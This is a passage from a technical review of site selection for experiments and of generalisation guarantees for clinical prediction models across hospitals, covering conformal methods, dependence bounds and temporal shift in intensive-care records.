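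In theory, whether a lottery can beat the k-median choice depends on when the worst case is fixed. Imagine an opponent who sets the sites' true effects to do the team as much harm as possible. A lottery can help only if the opponent has to move before the draw. If the opponent moves afterwards, each possible sample has its own worst-case loss, and the average of these losses is never below the smallest. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example with two sites and one visit in which a fixed choice has a worst-case loss 60% higher than the best lottery's, though they designed the example to make deliberate choice look bad. The hospital case seems closer to the version in which the opponent moves first, because a finished predictor's error rates don't change in response to the draw.

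Even then, the best lottery need not give every site the same chance. Aradillas Fernández, Blanchet and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, calculated a nearly optimal lottery over three of the Bangladeshi corridors. When the results had to inform decisions in five others, the lottery gave the k-median choice a probability close to 0.7.

### Tests of calculation against chance

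Bouyamourn compared the methods on data from an experiment that tested smaller classes in 75 Tennessee schools. Each method chose schools from a random 40, and Bouyamourn compared the estimate from the chosen schools with the effect in the other 35. In some runs, Bouyamourn first altered the data to make those 35 schools one to three standard deviations more disadvantaged. The table shows the average error in test-score points.

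| Method | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-median | 0.37 | 3.83 | 6.95 | 8.97 |
| Synthetic purposive sampling | 1.91 | 1.73 | 4.79 | 7.01 |
| Stratified | 2.58 | 1.75 | 4.15 | 6.11 |
| Simple random | 1.63 | 4.18 | 7.30 | 9.12 |
| Bouyamourn's method | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.21 | 2.61 |

With no shift, the k-median rule had less than a quarter of the error of random selection. Once the later schools differed, it did hardly any better than random selection. Synthetic purposive sampling and the stratified draw were worse than random selection with no shift but better with one. Their errors fell when the shift was small, which suggests that their samples already over-represented disadvantaged schools. This is unexpected for a stratified draw, and may mean that the strata were not sampled in proportion to their size.

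Bouyamourn's own method requires the researcher to specify the direction in which future sites may differ. It alternates between finding the most damaging shift in that direction and finding the sites that best withstand all the shifts found so far. It had an advantage here because Bouyamourn gave it the correct direction. A team that knows its model will be used in more rural hospitals would have the same advantage, but a team that guessed wrong might not benefit.

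In simulations from an earlier version of *Where to Experiment?* (Bouyamourn, 2025), optimised selection beat simple and stratified random sampling when the recorded features explained more than half of the variation in results. Random selection was safer when the features were uninformative.

*AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems for designing experiments, includes a case where choosing sites at random worked better than choosing them by calculation. The problem uses data from microcredit trials in seven countries, and the task is to test a few sites and then guess whether microcredit had a positive or negative effect at the rest. Random selection improved steadily as the number of tested sites grew, while a D-optimal design, which picks the sites that would make the coefficients of a linear model most precise, stopped improving.

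D-optimal designs favour extremes. With a straight-line model and the six hospitals, the design would include 0 and 10, and a third visit would go to 1 or 9 rather than anywhere nearer the middle. This is efficient if the straight-line model is right, but it may yield little useful information if unusual sites follow their own pattern. Wang and colleagues did not establish whether this caused the failure. Their result is a reason for caution about relying on a model, but it does not directly test the k-median rule, which favours central sites.

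The same collection of benchmarks includes a different task, in which adaptive methods search for the site with the largest effect by using earlier results to choose each new site. Uniform sampling generally did better than these methods on the microcredit data, but all of them outperformed it on data from an American health survey.

*Selecting Districts and Schools for Impact Studies in Education* (Litwok, Nichols and colleagues, 2023) included refusals, which most of these comparisons leave out. The study simulated a programme's effects in a national population of American schools, along with each district's and school's decision whether to take part. It tested every combination of three ways of choosing districts and the schools within them: starting with the largest, drawing at random with larger districts more likely to be chosen, and picking the most typical. Drawing districts at random,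 then either drawing schools at random or picking typical ones, gave the most consistently representative samples. For a hospital project, the nearest equivalent would be to draw health systems by lot and then choose typical hospitals within each.

A very small budget can favour an even narrower choice. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) studies pilot trials that must produce a statistically significant result before a larger trial can follow. With a small enough budget, the expected benefit is greatest when every participant comes from one subgroup. Results from a tiny trial are mostly noise, so it is best to recruit from the subgroup where a given amount of money is most likely to reveal an effect, provided that results there are also informative about the wider population. As the budget grows, a representative sample becomes best. This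 finding could guide a team that uses its first few hospitals only to decide whether a larger test is worthwhile, but not a team that needs those hospitals to represent the rest.

### Drawing lots within groups

A stratified draw uses known features of the sites but still selects them at random. For the six hospitals, the team would draw one at random from 0, 1 and 2, and another from 8, 9 and 10. The sample would always include both clusters, and each hospital would have a one in three chance of selection.

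A stricter version also requires the sample to match the population's averages. *sitePickR* (Badillo-Goicoechea, Olsen and Stuart, 2022) provides software for this, based on the cube method. The hospitals' average position is 5, and three pairs match it: 0 and 10, 1 and 9, and 2 and 8. Choosing one of these pairs at random again gives every hospital a one in three chance.

The table compares the designs in two situations. In the first, the error rate rises by one percentage point for each unit of the feature. In the second, the error rate depends only on the old software at 1 and 9. Typical errors are root-mean-square errors in the estimated average, in percentage points.

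| Design | Average total distance | Typical error, feature matters | Typical error, software matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-median | 4.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Simple random | 12.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Stratified random | 5.3 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Balanced random | 5.3 | 0 | 7.1 |

Stratifying removes most of the error when the team has picked the right feature and adds little error when it has picked the wrong one. Balancing is riskier, because in this example the two hospitals with old software are always either both selected or both left out. All three random designs are right on average in both situations. But with only one hospital from each group, the team can't estimate its margin of error from the sample alone, so two from each would be better if it can visit four hospitals.

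Some grouped designs don't choose sites at random. Olsen describes a method by Tipton in which researchers form the groups by cluster analysis, then approach the sites nearest the centre of each group first. With these six hospitals, the method again gives 1 and 9, and it has the same weakness as the k-median rule.

### The guarantee each design supports

| Design | What the team can claim | What has to be true |
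|---|---|---|
| Random, simple or stratified | With stated confidence, at least a certain share of listed hospitals meet the target | The selected hospitals take part |
| k-median | The worst-case loss is as small as any fixed choice allows | The distances really do limit how far results differ |
| Bayesian | Expected welfare is as high as possible | The prior is a fair description of the sites |
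| Synthetic purposive | The squared error of predictions for unvisited sites has an upper limit | Results vary smoothly with the recorded features |

The assumption behind the k-median rule can support a much stronger claim than a small random sample can. Suppose error rates change by at most one percentage point per unit of distance, and the team measures 6% at hospital 1 and 8% at hospital 9. Then the other two hospitals in the lower cluster must have error rates between 5% and 7%, and the other two in the upper cluster between 7% and 9%. Two visits are therefore enough to show that all six hospitals meet a 10% target.

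If the true limit is five points per unit, the ranges widen to 1–11% and 3–13%, and the claim fails. The two visits can't show which limit is right, because a difference of two points over eight units doesn't indicate how much hospitals vary within a cluster.

### From treatment effects to predictors

These results apply almost unchanged when a team tests a finished predictor to decide where to install it. The treatment effect is then the benefit of installing the predictor at a hospital. The main difficulty is finding features that predict where it will fail. A team could first test it in a few dozen randomly drawn hospitals and check how much of the variation in error rates the features explain. Utilities' characteristics left most of the decline in Opower's savings unexplained, so the team's features may not explain much either.

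Training is further from what the theory covers, because the choice of hospitals also changes the predictor. Bouyamourn's distinction between estimating an average effect and estimating how the effect varies across sites offers a closer parallel. For an average, the sample only needs the right centre, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. To learn a whole function, the team needs sites spread across the full range, because the error bound depends on squared distances and so rises steeply with wide gaps.

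If a seventh hospital is added at 25, the two criteria choose different sites. With two visits, minimising total distance selects hospital 1 and either 9 or 10, which leaves the new hospital at least 15 units from any visited one. Minimising total squared distance selects the new hospital and either 2 or 8. A predictor also has to learn a function from patients' records to diagnoses, so the wider spread is probably the better guide for choosing training hospitals. But none of these studies trained a predictor on the sites it selected, and a hospital with an unusual patient mix may add little if its records look like those of other hospitals.

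Theorems that assume i.i.d. training domains don't apply to a training set chosen by calculation. A held-out test still works, because only the test hospitals have to be drawn at random. A team that can collect data from 40 hospitals could choose 11 by calculation for training and draw 29 at random from the rest for testing. If the model passes at all 29, the result supports the claim that it would pass at no fewer than 90% of the remaining hospitals.

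## Guarantees that need less than independence

A team that takes its hospitals from a few vendors or health systems can't rely on theorems about i.i.d. domains. Some guarantees hold under weaker conditions, but each replaces a different part of the i.i.d. assumption with something else. Not all of them provide a number the team could show to a hospital considering installing the model.

### Ranking errors

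Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. A team runs it on nine patients who were not in the training data and records how far off each prediction was. If a tenth patient is exchangeable with these nine, the tenth error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. If the largest of the nine errors is four days, a range of four days either side of the prediction will contain the tenth patient's true stay with a probability of at least 90%.

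With n recorded errors and a target of 1 − α, the width comes from the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This works for any distribution of patients and any model, though a bad model gives wide ranges. If the rank comes out larger than n, the range is infinite. With eight errors and a target of 90%, for example, the formula asks for the ninth smallest of eight.

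### Ranking hospitals

As Dunn and colleagues pointed out, a patient at a new hospital is not exchangeable with a pool of patients from old ones. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, solve this by ranking whole domains. They drop independence between domains and require only that the new domain is exchangeable with the old ones. Their split method has four steps:

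1. Divide the hospitals at random into a training group and a calibration group, and fit the model on the training group.
2. In each calibration hospital i, find Sᵢ, the size of error that a share 1 − α of patients stay within (with a small correction for the number of patients).
3. Rank the K calibration hospitals by Sᵢ and take the value with rank ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉.
4. Use that value as the margin either side of every prediction in the new hospital.

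With probability at least 1 − δ, the ranges then contain the true value for at least a share 1 − α of the new hospital's patients. (For a diagnosis, the range becomes a set of possible labels.)

The rank in step 3 can't exceed K, which means that

$$K \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1.$$

A 90% claim about the new hospital therefore requires at least nine calibration hospitals, and a 95% claim requires at least 19. With fewer hospitals, the range is infinite no matter how many patients each one supplies.

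The 90% is an average over draws of both the calibration hospitals and the new one. If hospitals are i.i.d., a team with nine has a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of getting a margin that is wide enough in fewer than 80% of hospitals. Nine hospitals are enough here because the guarantee only has to hold on average, while the earlier held-out test needed 29 to support 95% confidence in a share of at least 90%.

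For teams with few hospitals, Duchi and colleagues offer a jackknife method that uses every hospital both to fit models and to measure their errors. It leaves out each hospital in turn, fits a model to the rest and measures that model's errors on the hospital left out. The final range runs from the lowest of these models' predictions minus a margin based on the errors to the highest plus the same margin. Nine hospitals can support a 90% guarantee this way, whereas splitting the hospitals evenly between fitting and measuring errors requires 18.

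Duchi and colleagues tried both methods on 15 laboratory electrodes that measure dopamine, with about 20,000 readings from each. They picked five electrodes at random for training and calibration, tested on the other ten and repeated this 100 times. Both methods reached the intended coverage, and the jackknife gave shorter ranges. But for claims much above 67%, the split method returned the entire possible range of 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. This is because halving five electrodes leaves at most three for calibration, and by the ranking argument three can support at most a 75% claim. The split method did better when they used 50 of 219 wildlife cameras for training and calibration.

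A single unusual domain can make the ranges wide for every domain, because a high claimed coverage depends on the worst calibration domains. Duchi and colleagues therefore label a few examples from the new domain, 30 readings per electrode or 20 photographs per camera, and scale the margin to the size of the errors there. This narrowed the average range and maintained coverage.

In both experiments, the test domains were chosen at random from the same pool as the others, so they were exchangeable by design. The results are good evidence about how wide the ranges will be, but no evidence that an electrode in a person's brain, where the researchers hope to use such models, would be exchangeable with electrodes in a laboratory.

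### Twenty labelled examples from the new domain

Before installing a model, a hospital can often label a few of its own patients. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, August 2026) uses these patients both to adjust the predictions and to calibrate the ranges. The method treats the new hospital as an ordinary one whose remaining patients have not arrived yet. It sets the new hospital's total number of patients to that of a randomly chosen old hospital, which it then removes from the calibration group. It uses half of the labelled patients to help fit a local prediction and adds the prediction errors for the other half to the calibration errors.

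The guarantee covers the next patient at the new hospital. It requires exchangeable hospitals, i.i.d. patients within each hospital, and sample sizes unrelated to what the hospitals are like. The last condition is doubtful because large hospitals treat different patients from small ones, but a collector can satisfy it by taking the same number of patients from each.

Mallick and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting the incomes of immigrants who worked full time in California. Each domain was a census area. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 areas for reference and one for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage.

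| Labelled people from the new area | Average width of range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 15 | $200,557 | 95.0% |
| 20 | $174,906 | 93.8% |

With 20 labelled people from the new area, the newer method's ranges averaged about $175,000 wide. That is 67% narrower than the $531,277 average from the older method by Lee and colleagues, which can't use the new area's data. Ordinary conformal prediction on those 20 people alone gave an average width of $211,223, and it gave infinite ranges with 15 or fewer people. A range of $175,000 is still too wide to be much use for predicting one person's income.

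This guarantee is weaker than the one by Duchi and colleagues in one respect. Its 90% chance for the next patient is an average over hospitals, so ranges that always work in nine hospitals out of ten and never work in the tenth would satisfy it.

### Causes that hospitals share

A national rule on how to code diagnoses affects every hospital at once. It makes hospitals dependent, but they can still be exchangeable. In the terms of de Finetti's theorem, the distribution picked first is Q_θ, where θ is the coding rule in force, and the hospitals are then independent draws from it. With ν for the distribution of θ, the guarantee is an average over all the rules that might have been in force:

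$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \int \Pr(\text{success} \mid \theta)\, d\nu(\theta) \ge 1-\delta.$$

By itself, this inequality applies only to the average over θ, not to the present value of θ. An average of 90% could come from 100% under one rule and 80% under the rule now in force. De Finetti's theorem prevents this here because the hospitals are i.i.d. once θ is fixed. The ranking argument therefore also works for the present rule, as long as the calibration hospitals and the new hospital all follow it.

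However, the data then cover hospitals under only one rule. If the rule changes before installation, the new hospital is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the rule affects errors far more than anything else, and a new rule is as likely to raise them as to lower them. The new hospital then has about a 50% chance of being worse than all nine calibration hospitals, instead of 10%. Calibrating on more hospitals under the old rule would not reduce this chance.

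A vendor affects only some hospitals, and in this case the guarantee holds only on average. TruBridge supplies 7.6% of acute care hospitals, so a model could fail in all of them and still satisfy a 90% guarantee for hospitals in general. Duchi and colleagues proved that this weakness is unavoidable for individual domains, because when there are very many possible domains, a method that guaranteed coverage in each one without further assumptions would usually have to return infinite ranges. They also showed that a guarantee is possible for each of a few known groups of domains, and hospitals can be grouped this way by vendor.

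### Training hospitals that depend on each other

The earlier study that took three hospitals from one region does not satisfy even exchangeability if its model is meant for the whole country. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) covers this case by allowing the training domains to depend on each other in any way, provided that the test domains are independent of them and that each domain, on its own, is a draw from the same Q.

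Their bound limits the chance that the average risk in the test domains, L_test, differs from the average risk in the n training domains, L_train, by ε or more:

$$\Pr\{|L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}|\ge\epsilon\}\;\le\;\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,\lambda\epsilon}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{I(f;e_i)}\;+\;\frac{1}{\epsilon\lambda(1-\lambda)}\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(\phi;e)}+2L^*\right).$$

- I(f; eᵢ) is the mutual information between the trained predictor f and training domain i, meaning how much one reveals about the other.
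- I(φ; e) is how much the model's internal features φ reveal about which domain an example came from.
- L* is the lowest average risk that any classifier using those features could reach.
- M is the largest possible loss, and λ is any number between 0 and 1.

The first term is an average over training domains, so adding more of them need not make it smaller. If the ten training hospitals were all copies of one hospital, the term would be as large as for that hospital alone. If the training domains are independent, the separate amounts of information add up to no more than the total that f reveals about all of them, which gives

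$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{I(f;e_i)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(f;e_1,\ldots,e_n)}{n}}.$$

The term then shrinks with the square root of n if the total stays the same. Dong and colleagues add that with i.i.d. test domains, they could divide their test-side bounds by the number of those domains.

A hospital could do little with this result, because the amounts of information depend on Q, which nobody knows, and the bound is very loose. With errors counted as 0 or 1, ε = 0.1 and the best choice of λ for the second term, the part with L* by itself equals 80L*. If even the best classifier misclassifies 1.25% of patients, the bound on the probability reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing.

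Dong and colleagues' independence condition can fail for hospitals, although they describe it as trivially satisfied in practice. If a company trains a model on some of a health system's hospitals and then sells it to the others, the test hospitals depend on the training ones.

The bound led to a training method, IDM, which makes the features and the training gradients more alike across domains. On the seven data sets of DomainBed, IDM averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 68.7% for ordinary training, when models were selected using test-domain data. Most of that gain came from ColoredMNIST, and on the other six data sets the difference was about 0.6 points.

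### Counting the links between hospitals

Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, also assume that the training domains, or tasks, are identically distributed but allow them to be dependent. As in Baxter's model, the learner uses general knowledge from earlier tasks when it trains on each new one. They represent the dependence as a graph with a point for each task and a line between every two dependent tasks.

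The proof sorts the tasks into groups so that no two tasks in a group are dependent, and applies standard arguments to each group. According to the survey *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022), Janson used a similar idea in 2004 to extend a classic inequality to sums of dependent variables. Pentina and Lampert took their version from *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009), which applied it to individual data points.

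Let w be the number of groups. (The full theorem also allows fractional groups, which can lower w.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{risk on a new task} \;\le\; \text{average risk on the old tasks} + \sqrt{\frac{w}{n}}\left(K+\ln\frac{w}{\delta}+\frac18\right),$$

where K measures how far the learner has moved from its starting assumptions. Both risks here are true expected risks. As in their bound for i.i.d. tasks, a further term covers the error in measuring them. Independent tasks have no lines between them, so w = 1. Otherwise n tasks count as n/w independent ones.

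If 100 hospitals come from ten health systems, ten from each, and are dependent only within each system, then each group can hold only one hospital per system. So w = 10, and the 100 hospitals count as ten. The earlier design-effect calculation, which assumed a correlation of 0.3, counted them as 27. The counts differ because a line in the graph shows that two hospitals are dependent but not how strongly, so a correlation of 0.01 lowers the count as much as a correlation of 1.

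This makes the method a poor fit for vendors, whose effect is probably weak but widespread. If the 100 hospitals came in equal batches from two randomly chosen vendors, w would be 50 and the hospitals would count as two. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) gives an example in which the number of groups is half the number of observations, and states that its bounds become trivial there. If the team drew every hospital at random from the whole country, the graph would have no lines, no matter how many used Epic.

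Even ten effective hospitals are too few for a useful guarantee, because the added term is at least 1.7 at 95% confidence and an error rate can't exceed 1. A better choice of one constant in the proof would reduce the term to about 0.5, which is still too large.

### When the distribution of tasks changes

Pentina and Lampert's second result also drops the assumption that tasks are identically distributed. Each task may come from a new distribution that depends on what happened before. The learner looks for a transfer procedure, a way to use the previous task's data when training on the current one, rather than for lessons that apply to all tasks.

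Instead of a fixed Q, they assume that each candidate procedure has the same expected error at every step, whatever the history. Their example is a classification problem in which the data rotate by 30 degrees from one task to the next. A procedure that rotates the old data by 30 degrees before reusing them works equally well every time, although no two successive tasks have the same distribution.

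They chose the angle of rotation by minimising their bound, using 2 to 11 tasks of ten examples each. The average error on the next task was 14.2%, compared with 15.0% without transfer and 13.5% with the correct angle. The bound was therefore useful for choosing a procedure, but it guaranteed nothing about the error, because with 11 tasks and 95% confidence it adds more than 1 to an error rate that can be at most 1.

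For hospitals that share a vendor, the tasks could be successive versions of the software, and the procedure could be converting old records to the new format. The assumption would be reasonable for a series of similar small updates. It would fail at the first update that was much larger than the rest, and nobody can predict from past versions when that will happen.

### Using known relations between domains

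The other results treat links between hospitals as a nuisance. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, use them to make better predictions. Their method, D³G, trains a separate output layer for each training domain on top of shared features. For a new domain t, it averages the outputs, giving more weight to related domains:

$$\hat f_t(x) = \frac{\sum_i a_{it}\,\hat f_i(x)}{\sum_i a_{it}}.$$

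The relation a between two domains comes partly from known facts, such as the distance between two countries, and partly from a small network that learns which facts matter. In an example with satellite images, Turkey is geographically close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but its architecture shows European influence, and the learned relations weakened its link to those two countries.

What replaces the usual link through Q is an assumption that similar domains have similar best predictors. The predictors for two domains may differ by at most a constant times the distance between the domains' features, much like the distance limits behind the k-median rule. If the method averages over all training domains within a distance B, and each of n domains has m examples, the excess risk is at most of order

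$$B + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m\,n\,B^{r}}},$$

where r is the number of features and C measures the flexibility of the predictors. A larger B brings in less similar domains, and a smaller one leaves fewer to average.

The theorem still needs well-spread domains. It assumes that each domain's features are uniformly distributed, but if the training domains were completely dependent, they could all have the same features, and the new domain would usually have no neighbour. Having many features causes the same problem. With 100 evenly spread hospitals, features scaled from 0 to 1 and B = 0.1, a typical new hospital has about 20 neighbours on one feature, three on two and usually none on three. In a toy experiment, D³G failed on the test domains that had no training domain nearby.

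It did well on real data. Yao and colleagues report the following results, with worst-region accuracy for satellite images and AUROC for protein binding.

| Data | Ordinary training | D³G |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worldwide | 34.9% | 39.5% |
| Satellite images, Asia | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Protein binding, larger set of proteins | 74.1% | 78.7% |

Part of the gain did not depend on relations. On the Asian images, an unweighted average of the separate outputs reached 26.9%. Known relations raised this to 27.4%, and known and learned relations together raised it to 28.1%. Learned relations alone lowered it to 21.2%, though they helped on protein binding.

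A team could treat a shared vendor as a known relation between hospitals, so that predictions for a new Oracle Health hospital relied mostly on what the model learned at other Oracle Health hospitals. This might well improve the predictions, but the theorem gives no error rate to quote, because its constants are unknown and nothing in the data confirms that hospitals with the same vendor have similar best predictors.

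### What a team could tell a new hospital

| Result | What it drops | What it requires instead | Usable statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and colleagues | Independence | The new hospital is exchangeable with the calibration hospitals | Yes, about most patients in the hospital |
| Mallick and colleagues | Independence between hospitals | Exchangeable hospitals, with sample sizes unrelated to their type | Yes, about the next patient |
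| Dong and colleagues | Independence among training hospitals | Test hospitals independent of training hospitals, same Q | No |
| Pentina and Lampert, linked tasks | Independence among training hospitals | A known graph of links, same Q | Not without thousands of unlinked hospitals |
| Pentina and Lampert, changing tasks | Independence and a fixed Q | A transfer procedure with constant expected error | No |
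| Yao and colleagues | A single predictor for all hospitals | Features that limit how far the best predictors differ | No, but perhaps better predictions |

Only the two conformal methods give a numerical guarantee. A team can adapt the one by Duchi and colleagues to vendors by ranking each vendor's hospitals separately. Among 50 calibration hospitals drawn at random, about 22 would use Epic, 11 Oracle Health and seven MEDITECH. The Epic and Oracle Health groups are large enough for a 90% claim about a new hospital with the same vendor. Seven MEDITECH hospitals support a claim of at most 87.5%, so the team would have to draw two more MEDITECH hospitals to reach 90%.

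If the vendor is missing from the data, the vendors become the domains. Five vendors could support at most an 83% claim, and only if the sixth were exchangeable with them, which is hard to defend for a company with an unusual product. Health systems are more promising because there are about 400 of them. A team that draws ten systems at random, and one hospital at random from each, can make a 91% claim about a random hospital in an eleventh system, provided it fitted the model on other data or used the jackknife.

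## One hospital before and after a change of records software

The conformal guarantees apply when a new hospital is compared with others that the team observed at about the same time. But an existing hospital can also become a new domain when it replaces its software or one of its blood tests, because a model that worked there last year then receives different data. To cover this, Q has to be a distribution over changes to a system, as Eastwood and colleagues suggested it could be. Each domain is then a hospital-period, meaning one hospital during one period, such as a year.

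The i.i.d. assumption is harder to defend for periods than for hospitals. A collector can draw hospitals at random from a list, but can't sample years that haven't happened yet. Neighbouring years also resemble each other more than distant ones do, because a hospital that installs new software in 2008 still has it in 2009. Shuffling the years would destroy that pattern, so they aren't even exchangeable.

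### The switch of 2008

The MIMIC intensive-care records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 the hospital replaced its clinical software, Philips's CareVue, with a system called MetaVision, which stored every measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for example, was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision.

Users of the public data could not easily see how this affected a model. To protect privacy, MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200, so researchers usually split patients at random into training and test sets. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years under a special agreement and tested models chronologically, as a hospital would have used them.

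They took 21,877 patients' first stays in intensive care. From the first 24 hours of each stay, the models predicted whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would last more than three days. The inputs were 181 laboratory results and vital signs, plus a few demographic facts. For every test year from 2003 to 2012, Nestor and colleagues trained the models in three ways:

- on 2001 and 2002 only, like a hospital that installs a model and never updates it
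- on the year just before the test year, like a hospital that retrains annually on fresh data
- on all earlier years, like a hospital that retrains annually on everything it has.

The table gives results for predicting death with the third method. The drop is the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
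|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network built for missing data) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, performance collapsed after the change of software, although the models had been retrained every year. Most were slow to recover, and only GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. A model trained on CareVue records relies on item 211 for heart rate, but that item is always missing from MetaVision records, which use item 220045 instead. More years of CareVue records would not have helped, because nothing in them connects item 220045 with heart rate.

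Shuffling hides the problem because it puts records from both systems into the training set. The random forest scored 0.82 on shuffled raw data but averaged 0.76 when predicting later years. The shuffled score is a fair estimate of performance on other patients from the years already covered, but a hospital installing a model needs to know how well it will perform in future years.

### Sixty-eight clinical concepts

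Nestor and colleagues' remedy was the grouped codes in the table. With expert help, they sorted the 181 measurements by hand into 68 clinical concepts, converted each group to common units and averaged the values. For example, they put both heart rate codes in one group, and glucose readings from finger pricks, serum and whole blood in another. This cut the random forest's largest drop from 0.29 to 0.06 when predicting deaths, and from 0.10 to 0.03 when predicting long stays.

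Automatic methods did less well. Compressing the raw data into 68 statistical components gave worse results than using the data unchanged. Grouping the codes by matching their descriptions to a medical dictionary somewhat improved the results of logistic regression and GRU-D, but not those of the other two models.

Grouping worked because it roughly satisfied a restriction on how the data could shift. A racing heart means much the same for a patient whichever program records it, and grouping let the models use that fact. Random sampling can't explain the result, because the years before 2008 contained no change of software to learn from.

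The result has two limits. First, the people who built the groups could see both lists of codes. A hospital in 2007 could have done the same only once it had MetaVision's list, though it would not have needed any patient outcomes from the new system. Second, the result comes from one switch in one hospital, so it shows that a drop of 0.29 can happen but not how large the drop would be in a typical hospital.

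### The same hospital after 2008

The next big change at Beth Israel came in 2015, when the hospital moved its codes for diagnoses and treatments from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10). This raised the number of available codes from about 13,000 to 68,000.

That change falls inside the test period of *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a well-known benchmark of five data sets that change over time, including yearbook photographs, news headlines and a newer edition of MIMIC covering 2008 to 2019. For the MIMIC data, models were trained on diagnosis and treatment codes from 2008 to 2013 and tested on predicting deaths in hospital from 2014 onwards. With ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.91 on held-out patients from the training years and 0.73 on patients from the later years.

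Yao and colleagues selected their data sets for gradual change, but part of this fall was probably sudden. Their published average and worst scores imply an AUROC of about 0.80 for 2014 to 2016 and 0.66 for 2017 to 2019, when the hospital used only ICD-10. A change of coding would produce that pattern, but gradual change would also lower the later score.

None of the other 12 methods in the benchmark was consistently better than ordinary training. The researchers treated overlapping windows of time as domains so that they could use methods made for domain generalisation. On the medical data this gave the methods very little to learn from, because the training set had only two three-year blocks, both from before the coding change. CORAL scored 0.78 on predicting deaths and ordinary training scored 0.73, but ordinary training's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 between repeated runs, which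 is larger than the difference between the two scores. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) had also used time periods as domains, and according to the *Wild-Time* paper, the specialised methods in that study produced less robust models than ordinary training.

Grouping codes worked less well this time. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) merged the old and new codes into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They then trained a separate model on each year of the same hospital's data and tested it on every other year. Models still did best on years that used the same coding system as their training year. Heart rate is the same quantity under either of its codes, but the change to ICD-10 appears to have moved some conditions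 and procedures from one chapter to another, so a chapter with the same name no longer covered the same patients.

### How models age in service

These studies simulate deployment with old records. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, instead followed four AI systems in actual use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, without anyone changing the models or their thresholds. Besides AUROC, the study measured calibration, which is how well predicted risks match how often the events occur. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

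| System | AUROC before use | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The AUROC of the first two systems fell by only 0.01 in their first six months, but their calibration had already worsened. They still ranked patients almost as well as before but gave many of them the wrong risk, which matters when a ward acts on every score above a fixed threshold. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the mix of patients. But all four systems belong to one organisation, so they should not count as four independent cases, because a single change in its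 record-keeping could have affected several of them.

A model's performance keeps falling over longer periods. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts from the records of Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston hospitals. On patients from 2020, a model trained on data up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, and one trained on data up to 2015 had 0.824. Their method, ADAPT, combines models from past years and optimises for the worst plausible mixture of them. After eight years it had lost 7.7% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 12.1% for a model trained on all the pooled past data and more than 17% for models trained on a single year.

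Some models' performance declines little over time. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) reports on a system that reads emergency departments' triage notes. The system found 79% of self-harm cases in its original test data and 76% at the same hospital over the next four years.

Not every change in a hospital does harm, and the harmless ones can be hard to guess in advance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model for predicting deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. In 2015 two of the hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the researchers detected no shift in the data. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests caused shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

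### Why one update counts once

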